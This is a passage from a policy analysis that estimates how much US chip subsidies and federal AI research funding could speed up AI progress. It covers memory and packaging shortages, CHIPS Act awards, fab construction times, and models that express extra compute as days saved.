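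Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, partly because TSMC had no reason to build more packaging lines than its wafers could fill. But it hadn't eased much by September, when *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both chip processes and CoWoS packaging were still in short supply.

Packaging could be scarce or plentiful in 2027. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. DIGITIMES expects customers to need about 180,000 a month. If capacity climbs steadily between those two figures over the year, it will average about 167,000, 8% less than customers need. If TSMC reaches its target early, packaging will be plentiful.

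Memory will probably stay scarce for longer. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the newest generation. Newer accelerators also need more HBM. Each Rubin chip has 50% more than the first chips of the previous generation, Blackwell, so HBM output would have to grow by 50% just to supply as many Rubin chips as it once did Blackwell chips.

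All three big memory makers expect the shortage to last. Samsung has already allocated its entire 2027 supply of HBM4 and expects the shortage to get worse that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology site. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. SK Hynix forecasts a shortage through 2030. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* notes that these companies need to talk up their future profits.

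Memory makers' contracts are better evidence than their forecasts. Samsung's long-term agreements cover 60% to 70% of its capacity, and SK Hynix has committed more than half of what it plans to make in 2027 and 2028. Even so, memory makers may be building too much. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that investors were worried about this, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raised the risk of overcapacity.

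There is less evidence about powered data-centre space. Chiam and colleagues count data centres and power among the major constraints, but say the largest cloud companies would spend even more if they could get the chips. Powered space could become the tighter limit as chip output grows. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, 26 million new accelerators would draw 39 gigawatts, more than Britain's average electricity use.

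Wafers will most likely remain the scarcest input through most of 2027, with memory close behind, and memory will most likely become the scarcest in 2028. TSMC plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027 and to open new 3-nanometre fabs in 2027 and 2028, while the memory makers expect no comparable relief. The order is uncertain, though. SK Hynix estimates that demand for HBM is about twice the supply, so memory may already limit production of some accelerators.

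### Whether public money goes to the bottlenecks

Judged by how the money was allocated, the factory grants match these shortages fairly well. Of the $30.7 billion that the Commerce Department had awarded by January 2025, about 59% was for leading-edge processor chips and about 20% for leading-edge memory, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Research funding has been less steady. Congress gave the Commerce Department $11 billion for chip research, but Commerce later cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion, as Congress's auditor reported in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (Government Accountability Office, 2026). Commerce also cancelled or paused awards under a national programme for advanced packaging. It now makes research awards to individual companies and takes a small ownership stake in each.

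One round of these awards, in July 2026, deals with the supply of AI computing. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists planned awards of up to $874 million. (NIST is the Commerce agency that runs the programme.) The money breaks down as follows:

- *Optical links, $330 million.* GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million for co-packaged optics, which places optical connections right beside the processor so that data can leave it as light. Aeluma would get $30 million for materials used in such links.
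- *Memory, $245 million.* Kepler would develop a new type of memory for AI.
- *Packaging, $190 million.* Multibeam would get $140 million for ways to stack and connect chips, and Thintronics $50 million for insulating materials.
- *Other work, $109 million.* Extropic would get $75 million for an experimental processor that uses random heat fluctuations to compute. Obsidia would get $34 million for detecting counterfeit or malicious components.

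About half of the total would therefore go to memory and packaging, both of which are scarce. But the awards pay for research into new products, while the shortages are of existing ones. Kepler's memory, for instance, would still need a factory once it was developed, and probably wouldn't reach accelerators in large numbers before the end of the decade.

Commerce claims that the GlobalFoundries award will speed up domestic research and development of co-packaged optics by two to three years. Even if so, the effect on AI would be much smaller. The technology's faster links let large groups of accelerators work together with less waiting and less electricity, but they don't increase the number of accelerators. The claim also covers only American research. If a foreign supplier would have sold AI developers the same technology just as soon, the award changes where they buy it but barely changes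 their compute.

None of this money is certain yet, because Commerce must examine and approve each project before a letter of intent can become a final award. GlobalFoundries (2026) described its $300 million as a letter of intent in September, and ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips* described all seven awards that way in October. Commerce doesn't appear to have made any of them final since.

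Commerce has moved faster on quantum computing, which has little bearing on AI compute because today's AI models don't run on quantum computers. In May 2026 it signed nine letters of intent worth $2.013 billion (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*). It finalised five of these awards on 8 September, for up to $775 million (Hsiao 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). In November it finalised two more, up to $100 million for Atom Computing (NIST 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*) and up to $38 million for Diraq (in a similar NIST notice). The final quantum awards total up to $913 million, more than the whole July round for AI computing.

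A further round in October, also at the letter-of-intent stage, would provide up to $389 million for power electronics. Two companies developing fusion energy would get $260 million of it. Vertical Semiconductor would get $73 million for chips that deliver power more efficiently, which it plans to demonstrate in an AI data-centre rack.

The most direct help for packaging comes from a factory grant. In October Commerce let GlobalFoundries redirect up to $955 million of an existing award to optical chips, packaging and related products, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. The company will make silicon interposers, the layer in a CoWoS package that connects processor and memory. It has a $2 billion contract to supply them to TSMC, and output is due to rise from the first half of 2028. Because this production has a known customer, it is much more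 likely than the research awards to affect the supply of accelerators. But interposers are only one part of a package, and by 2028 packaging may no longer be the bottleneck.

### How long a fab takes

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It announced the second fab in December 2022, with production planned for 2026, and later postponed it by at least a year, partly because of uncertainty about its federal award. TSMC now expects mass production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). On these dates, the first fab takes about five years from announcement to production, and the second a little over four and a half.

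Building a fab in Taiwan seems to take about half as long. The commenter on Manheim's essay who put Arizona at four years guessed two to three for Taiwan. TSMC's plans suggest something similar, since a 3-nanometre fab it recently added in Tainan is due to start production in the first half of 2028. But that date is a target, and TSMC already has fabs, suppliers and experienced staff in Tainan. It had none of these in Arizona in 2020, so later fabs there may go up faster.

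Other American projects have been delayed too. Samsung postponed full-scale production at its fab in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025. Micron's first fab in Clay, New York, which would relieve the memory shortage, was due to open in 2028 and is now due in the third quarter of 2030.

The subsidy programme caused some of these delays, because Commerce took more than two years to make its first final award. The prospect of a grant may have temporarily delayed production at companies that would have built anyway. There is also evidence that the prospect of subsidies led companies to act earlier. A 2026 working paper that the Congressional Research Service cites found that chipmakers had begun hiring in anticipation of subsidies by June 2021, a year before the act passed.

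The Commerce Department pays most grants as companies reach agreed milestones, such as installing equipment, which gives the companies a reason to keep to a schedule. Intel lost that reason in August 2025, when the government took a stake in the company and dropped its remaining milestones. Intel's projects now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs.

TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, so wafers made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan, where they compete with Taiwanese wafers for packaging lines. Another commenter on Manheim's essay estimated that AI developers need 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to produce a model. So a fab announced in 2025, after Congress raised the tax credit, would open around 2030 at Arizona's pace and contribute to new AI models in 2031 or 2032.

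### Higher prices before more chips

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents slow supply through adjustment costs, which make compute more expensive to add quickly. These costs reflect the difficulty of scaling up production. Without them, investors in such a model would build enormous amounts of compute as soon as the returns looked good. The model follows investment from chips and fabs to AI capabilities, then to economic growth, and back to more investment.

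A simple textbook formula shows how this works, though GATE's own equations are more elaborate. Let x be the capacity that an industry adds in a year, as a share of what it already has, and let the cost be

C = x + 2x²,

where C is a multiple of the value of existing capacity and the 2 is an invented number that sets how steeply costs rise. Adding 10% costs 0.12, while adding 50% costs 1, so an expansion five times as large costs more than eight times as much. If an industry that is already growing by 50% gets 10% more to spend, it adds only about 6.5% more new capacity. The rest of the money goes on things like overtime and faster delivery of machines.

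GATE has a single planner for the whole economy, so it leaves out profits and competition between firms. In a real shortage, the owners of whatever is scarce collect much of the extra money. A tax credit doesn't let TSMC make more wafers this year, so its customers still pay the shortage price and TSMC keeps the credit. If the credit leads TSMC to order more machines, it has to wait for them. Tom's Hardware reports that chipmaking equipment, which used to arrive in three to six months, now takes up to eight. TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts to get its machines on time.

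Prices are already rising. According to the same report, which TSMC hasn't confirmed, the company was considering raising its 2027 prices by up to 20% for CoWoS and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers. Memory makers have also been earning more from ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues think customers who want extra HBM will have to outbid its buyers. Most of these increases come from demand, but they show how prices rise when buyers have more money and factories can't yet make more chips.

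The memory makers' profits suggest that they can pay for new plants themselves. SK Hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 632% higher than a year earlier, yet one of its new plants, a $13 billion project, won't start production until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Samsung's operating profit for the same quarter was about $75 billion, nearly twice the CHIPS Act's entire budget for manufacturing incentives. If these companies aren't building faster, it is because they lack cleanrooms and machines or fear a glut. A subsidy could ease that fear a little, but it wouldn't relieve the shortage of machines.

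The shortage may be over by the time subsidised plants open. The plants' extra output would then make chips cheaper for AI developers, unless other producers cut their output by as much.

### Whether new chips come too late

Manheim argues that chip production policy matters little, whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If AI takes off soon, the fabs governments are now subsidising will open too late. If it advances gradually, adding perhaps 1% to 5% a year to economic growth by 2030, he thinks it hardly matters who makes the chips, because they will go to whoever pays most and the countries that use AI most will gain most.

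Only the part about fast progress bears directly on whether subsidies bring dangerous AI closer. The rest is about which country benefits from AI, and a subsidy could add to the world's compute no matter which country benefits.

A commenter who works on chip export policy objected that timelines aren't simply short or long. They thought control over chips matters a great deal if advanced AI arrives between 2025 and 2035, and that a lead of two or three years in compute could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Another commenter estimated that designing an AI chip takes a year and a half to two years. Given this and the time needed to build a fab, they argued that policy could still change how much compute each country has five or six years later.

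Manheim answered that the delay should be counted from the announcement, which in Arizona came five years before the first chips. He thought most of the capacity for the next two to six years was already fixed. But he agreed that he had drawn too sharp a line between short and long timelines. He also agreed that chips are harder to substitute for one another than he had assumed, because buyers can't fully check their security and renting compute is a poor replacement for owning it. He came to think that export controls probably do matter, but he didn't extend this to chip production policy.

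He was right to separate export controls from subsidies, because an export control takes effect as soon as it stops a shipment, while a subsidy adds no chips until a factory is running. One of the commenters expected export controls to affect AI systems within a year or two.

Manheim's argument is weaker for subsidies that the government has already paid. TSMC's first Arizona fab is in production, and the second should open in 2027, soon enough to matter even if AI advances quickly. But so far, the Arizona site's output seems to have gone largely to products other than AI chips. Apple's chief executive said the site would make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and AMD's said the site makes her company's top server processors. Making these chips in Arizona may free some capacity in Taiwan, but the first fab uses a 4-nanometre process, and the worst shortage is at 3 nanometres.

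The argument is stronger for fabs that companies announce now to qualify for the tax credit. A fab announced in late 2026 and built at the pace of the first two Arizona fabs would open in 2031 and could bring forward only capabilities that would otherwise arrive after about 2032. If TSMC has learned to build as fast in Arizona as in Taiwan, that date could be around 2030.

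## How many days or months extra compute is worth

If a subsidised fab increases the supply of accelerators and AI developers get them in time, a dangerous capability may arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how long the chip industry would have taken to supply the same compute without the subsidy.

### From extra compute to days saved

The simplest model assumes that developers can build a capability once they have a fixed amount of compute, C*. Let C₀ be the compute they have today and g its annual growth rate, compounded continuously, so that after t years they have C₀e^(gt). Without the subsidy they reach C* after

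t₀ = ln(C*/C₀) / g

years. Now suppose the subsidy raises compute by a fraction x at every date. Developers start from (1 + x)C₀ and reach C* after

t₁ = [ln(C*/C₀) − ln(1 + x)] / g

years. The timeline effect is the difference:

t₀ − t₁ = ln(1 + x) / g.

C* cancels out, which is convenient because nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI needs.

If compute triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. Five percent more compute is then worth 0.049/1.1 = 0.044 years, or 16 days. If compute grows by 30% a year, g is about 0.26 and the same 5% is worth 68 days. The subsidy matters less when growth is fast, because the industry would soon have made the extra chips anyway.

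Five percent is a high estimate of how much compute a subsidy would add. A fab that supplied 100,000 extra 3-nanometre wafers a year would add about 2.5% to the accelerators shipped in 2027, so reaching 5% would take two such fabs that nobody would have built without the subsidy. For small increases, the time gained is almost proportional to the added compute, so 2.5% more compute is worth about 8 days when compute triples each year.

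### How fast compute is growing

Recent estimates suggest that the world's AI compute grows about threefold a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 and forecast that it would grow two- to threefold in 2026. It also estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025.

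Forecasters have underestimated this growth before. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicted 2.25-fold growth a year through 2027, from better chips (1.35-fold) and more of them (1.65-fold).

The table applies the formula to each rate. The last row covers the case where spending on chips stops growing. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so with flat spending, the stock of compute would eventually grow by about 30% a year.

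| Compute | Growth per year | Value of 5% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 13 days |
| World, since 2022 | 3.3× | 15 days |
| World, 2025 | 3× | 16 days |
| World, AI 2027's forecast | 2.25× | 22 days |
| World, low end for 2026 | 2× | 26 days |
| World, with flat spending | 1.3× | 68 days |

Subsidised fabs announced now will open around 2030 or later, so their effect depends more on how fast AI companies' compute grows in the 2030s than on how fast it grows today. Growth will probably be slower by then, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been outpacing the world's supply by taking a larger share of it, and they can't do that forever. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples, so they hold about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry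 would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Other forecasts differ on when the slowdown will come. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects one soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns from one step before they pay for the next. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pre-training compute would otherwise take until about 2050. But Epoch AI's *AI 2030* finds that investment, hardware, data and energy could all support current trends until 2030.

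For new fabs, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because even in the optimistic case current growth ends about when they open. In the 2030s, each 5% of extra compute seems more likely to be worth 26 to 68 days than the 13 to 16 days that current growth implies.

### Who gets the extra chips

These figures assume that the extra chips go to the same users and uses as existing ones, but they might not. The five companies that lead frontier AI development together had the computing power of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). All the chips in operation worldwide had the computing power of perhaps 16 million H100s.

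If the five companies took only their usual share of a 5% increase, the increase would be worth 13 days to a company whose compute quadruples every year. If they got all of it, their compute would rise by 13%, which would be worth 32 days. The second case is conceivable because these companies have been outbidding others for chips.

The effect also depends on what a company does with its chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to develop models and half to run them for customers. If OpenAI received 5% more compute and used all the extra for development, its development compute would rise by 10%, which is worth 25 days at fourfold growth a year. If it used all the extra to serve customers, the formula gives no effect.

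That zero is a bit too low. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 use more compute while they work on a question. Compute for running a model can therefore also improve what it does, so in *GATE* the share of tasks that AI can automate depends on compute for both running and training models.

### What better algorithms do to the estimate

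Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same capability, because their methods improve. Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in "effective compute", which is actual compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A. If A doubles, a developer gets as much from one chip as it used to get from two.

Suppose first that A grows at its own rate, a, whatever happens to the supply of chips. Effective compute then grows at g + a, and the timeline effect falls to

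ln(1 + x) / (g + a).

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, and with compute tripling each year, 5% more compute is worth 7.5 days, instead of the 16 it would be worth if algorithms didn't improve. The 95% confidence interval for algorithmic improvement is very wide, from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, which gives a range of 4 to 10 days.

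But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on chips. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much a larger E speeds up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

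If subsidies also raise experiment compute by 5%, algorithms eventually improve too, and effective compute rises by more than 5%. But effective compute was already growing faster than physical compute by the same proportion, so the two differences cancel and the timeline effect is again ln(1 + x)/g, or 16 days. The extra 5% gives developers the compute they would otherwise have had 16 days later. If algorithms depend only on compute, they also move ahead by 16 days, after a delay of some months while researchers run the extra experiments.

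The truth probably lies between these cases, because algorithms also depend on people. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version in which researchers have a weight of 0.67 in finding new algorithms and compute has a weight of 0.33. In this version, λ/β is 0.95 and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's have. With those numbers and compute tripling, 5% more compute is worth about 13 days. The gain is limited because extra compute doesn't make researchers arrive any sooner.

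| Value of 5% more compute, in days | Compute grows 3× a year | 2× a year | 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms don't improve | 16 | 26 | 68 |
| They improve 10× a year, independently of compute | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| They improve 3.5× a year, independently of compute | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| They depend on compute and researchers | 13 | 19 | 36 |
| They depend on compute alone | 16 | 26 | 68 |

The tenfold rate is a rough guess from the LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*. The table shows that the cause of algorithmic progress matters more than its speed, especially if compute growth slows to 30% a year, when the estimates range from one to ten weeks.

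### How strong the evidence is that algorithms depend on compute

An AI system's time horizon, as measured by the AI evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues started from the observation that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate. If algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, these trends imply that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. When they added researchers to the model, the reduction was still about 45%.

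They tested one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods stay almost the same while the compute varies, so any difference in performance should come from compute. Time horizon rose fairly steadily as training compute grew about 10,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, 5% more training compute lengthens a one-hour horizon by just over a minute.

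This test supports the link from training compute to capability, but it doesn't show whether extra experiments produce better algorithms. The model assumes they do, and its creators call that assumption plausible but contestable. Gains also showed some sign of leveling off at the largest scales, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

The first trend has also changed since. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) noted that horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. It suggested that companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, and would not be able to sustain that pace. If so, compute may still explain the acceleration, but growth in total compute is not a good guide to it.

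Whitfill and colleagues also used their model to forecast AI progress under OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

Those delays are much longer than the 16 or 68 days above because a lower growth rate widens the gap every year. A subsidy that makes the stock of compute 5% larger creates a gap that stays the same size. To bring AI forward by years, it would have to make compute grow faster year after year, and it isn't obvious how a tax credit at a fixed rate could do that. The forecast does imply that each percent of extra compute from subsidies will be worth more days if growth slows.

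Some algorithmic gains may depend on compute more directly, because they only improve efficiency in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed most of the measured gains to changes like this, mainly the switch to the transformer. In that case, extra training compute improves the efficiency factor A immediately, without new experiments, and the timeline effect rises back towards ln(1 + x)/g.

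Horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in the Llama and Qwen families, even though their algorithms differ, so neither family's methods gained an advantage with scale. But both families are transformers of about the same age, so comparing them can't detect the kind of change that mattered most in the earlier study. *GATE* doesn't model methods gaining an advantage with scale, and its documentation lists this as a limitation.

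Developers can also respond to scarce chips by spending more on algorithms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that this will partly make up for limits on compute. Conversely, a company with plenty of chips probably has less reason to use them efficiently, which would offset some of a subsidy's effect.

A reasonable central estimate is that 5% more compute is worth about 13 days while compute triples each year, and perhaps 20 to 35 days if growth slows to between 30% and 100% a year. These estimates fall by about 40% or more if progress in algorithms turns out to depend mainly on people.

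### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over AI research, chips will run the researchers as well as the experiments. A commenter in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and about 3.5 times slower with fully automated research.

The same relationship implies that 5% more compute speeds up algorithmic progress by about 2% with human researchers and 4% with AI researchers. That saves roughly 8 days from each year of research in the first case and 14 in the second.

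Extra compute saves more time per year of research once research is automated, but there may be much less than a year of research left. If automated research runs six times as fast, work that would have taken a year takes two months, and going 4% faster saves only two or three days. If a subsidy makes automation begin earlier, later capabilities arrive earlier by roughly the same number of days. Chips that first arrive during a very fast takeoff can't save much time, because the remaining research would soon be finished without them.

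A takeoff might instead stall for lack of compute, in which case extra chips would be worth a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers four inputs that could hold back AI systems as they improve themselves: human labour, and compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training. A shortage of any of the three kinds of compute would raise the value of a subsidised chip, while a shortage of human labour would lower it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the replacement of human researchers by AI but deliberately leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute, so it can't show how likely a takeoff is to stall for lack of compute.

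How much time extra compute saves depends largely on how easily researchers can make up for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, perhaps by designing them better, but if it is below 1, research eventually stalls without more compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers substitute easily for each other. When they accounted for useful experiments getting bigger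 as frontier models do, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that researchers can hardly replace experiments at all.

The data can't support the second version, although it makes more sense in principle. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of its training compute. Under that assumption, a company can run the same number of frontier-size experiments every year, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumed ratio also looks doubtful, since Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Even the first estimate comes from only four companies and relies on a lot of guesswork about wages and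 chip prices.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an intermediate elasticity of 0.7, taken from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and gives compute and labour equal weight. On these assumptions, an unlimited number of AI researchers could make software progress at most six times faster than today. Near that limit, more researchers add almost nothing and the speed of progress is proportional to compute, so 5% more compute saves about 17 days in every year that the stage lasts. But AI labs aren't much like factories, so 0.7 is only an illustration.

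### Whether the chips arrive before the capability

Any estimate in days also has to allow for the chance that the chips come too late.

The AI Futures Project publishes one of the best-known forecasts of fast AI progress. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

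In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its model and moved its forecasts slightly earlier. The older version extrapolated METR's time horizons. The new one also extrapolates AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and the three methods give similar dates.

A simplified version of the programming method shows how these forecasts work. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in about May 2028. The forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

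Kokotajlo's median implies at least an even chance that the automated coder arrives before a fab that opens in 2029. His colleague Brendan Halstead puts the probability of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which allows a rougher version of the whole calculation. If subsidised chips start to help developers in January 2030 and compute is doubling each year, 5% more compute is worth at most 26 days. That gain applies only in the 40% of cases where the automated coder hasn't arrived yet, so the expected effect is at most 10 days. If the chips start to help in January 2032 instead, and the 20 percentage points between 2030 and 2035 are spread evenly, the expected effect falls to about 8 days.

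The automated coder may not be the most dangerous milestone, though. In December 2025 another forecaster in the group, Eli Lifland, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow it within three years. So even if the fast forecast is right and the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, his estimate implies a 40% chance that superintelligence comes after mid-2031, when chips from fabs announced today could affect the later stages of AI development.

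Under slower forecasts the chips arrive in time, but a new fab's share of the world's compute shrinks as the industry grows. Imagine subsidised plants that start adding 5% to the world's annual output of compute in January 2030 and then keep making the same amount. By January 2034 they have made 20% of one year's output at the 2030 rate. If world output doubles annually, it is 16 times as large by then, and the industry could make those extra chips in 1.25% of a year, or 5 days. If output grows by 30% a year, the same chips represent 26 days of production. In general, plants that add a share s of world output when they open bring forward a capability that arrives u years later by about

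s × u × e^(−gu)

years. The effect peaks 1/g years after the plants open, which is less than a year and a half if output doubles annually and nearly four years if it grows by 30%.

Slow forecasts range widely. According to AI Futures Project, *GATE* predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its median settings, and a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with only eight parameters and predicts that AI research will be almost fully automated before either date. The table gives the effect in days for plants whose output starts to help in January 2030. It treats each arrival date after 2028 as January of that year. The last two columns assume instead that subsidies keep world output 5% higher every year.

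| Arrival of the capability | Fixed extra output, world output 2× a year | Fixed extra output, 1.3× a year | Always 5% more, 2× a year | Always 5% more, 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2032 (METR) | 9 | 22 | 19 | 28 |
| 2034 (*GATE*) | 5 | 26 | 24 | 44 |
| 2047 (2023 survey) | under 1 | 4 | 26 | 67 |

The columns with fixed output fit current policy better, because the tax credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. Congress would have to renew the credit repeatedly to keep output 5% higher until 2047. All of these figures would be smaller if they included algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on chips.

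A one-off subsidy therefore has almost as small an effect under the survey's late date as under the AI Futures Project's early date. The survey is also old, and its milestone is much harder to reach than an automated coder. The effect is largest if dangerous capabilities arrive in the early or mid-2030s and growth in compute has slowed by then.

Nobody can rule that out, because small changes in these models move the predicted dates by many years. METR found that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and disagreement about it was one reason the project added its two other methods.

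## Whether public funding of AI research speeds up the frontier

Better methods, like extra compute, can speed up AI progress. The US government funds research on them, mostly at universities and national laboratories. This funding can take effect sooner than a fab subsidy, because a research group can start work within months of winning a grant.

### What the government funds

Federal agencies budgeted about $4.2 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, up from $3.9 billion the year before. These totals are sums of the figures in the National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) for dedicated AI programmes and the AI part of other computing research.

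| Agency | AI research, fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 1.26 | Medicine |
| National Science Foundation | 0.89 | University research in most fields |
| Energy Department | 0.65 | Science, energy and nuclear weapons |
| Pentagon, without DARPA | 0.53 | Military uses |
| DARPA | 0.32 | High-risk military research |
| All others | 0.54 | Health, farming, standards and more |
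| Total | 4.19 | |

The president requested only $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026, but Congress often ignores such requests. He asked for $3.9 billion for the whole National Science Foundation (NSF) that year, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) counts its own AI spending slightly differently. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), it reports $965 million for fiscal 2025 and asks for $655 million for fiscal 2027. The money supports university research on machine learning, language, vision and robotics, along with a network of AI institutes and a good deal of education. Researchers don't always receive budgeted money on time. Scientific American reports that lawmakers questioned the White House's science adviser about nearly $1 billion in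 delayed NSF grants.

NSF also runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026), and NSF is now making it permanent. The Association of American Universities says in its *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) that NSF spends $700 million a year on training AI researchers and building research infrastructure such as NAIRR.

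The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to it (White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026)). That total covers many agencies and more than one year, so it isn't comparable with the annual budgets above. It includes more than $1.3 billion that the Pentagon plans to commit in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

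The Energy Department's AI budget was $769 million in fiscal 2025 and $889 million in 2026, and the department has requested $1.97 billion for 2027, according to its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. These sums include some purchases of commercial AI tools. Most of the increase would go to a new AI and quantum office, whose $1.2 billion request is largely for supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress have rejected that request, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for work on the Genesis Mission across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

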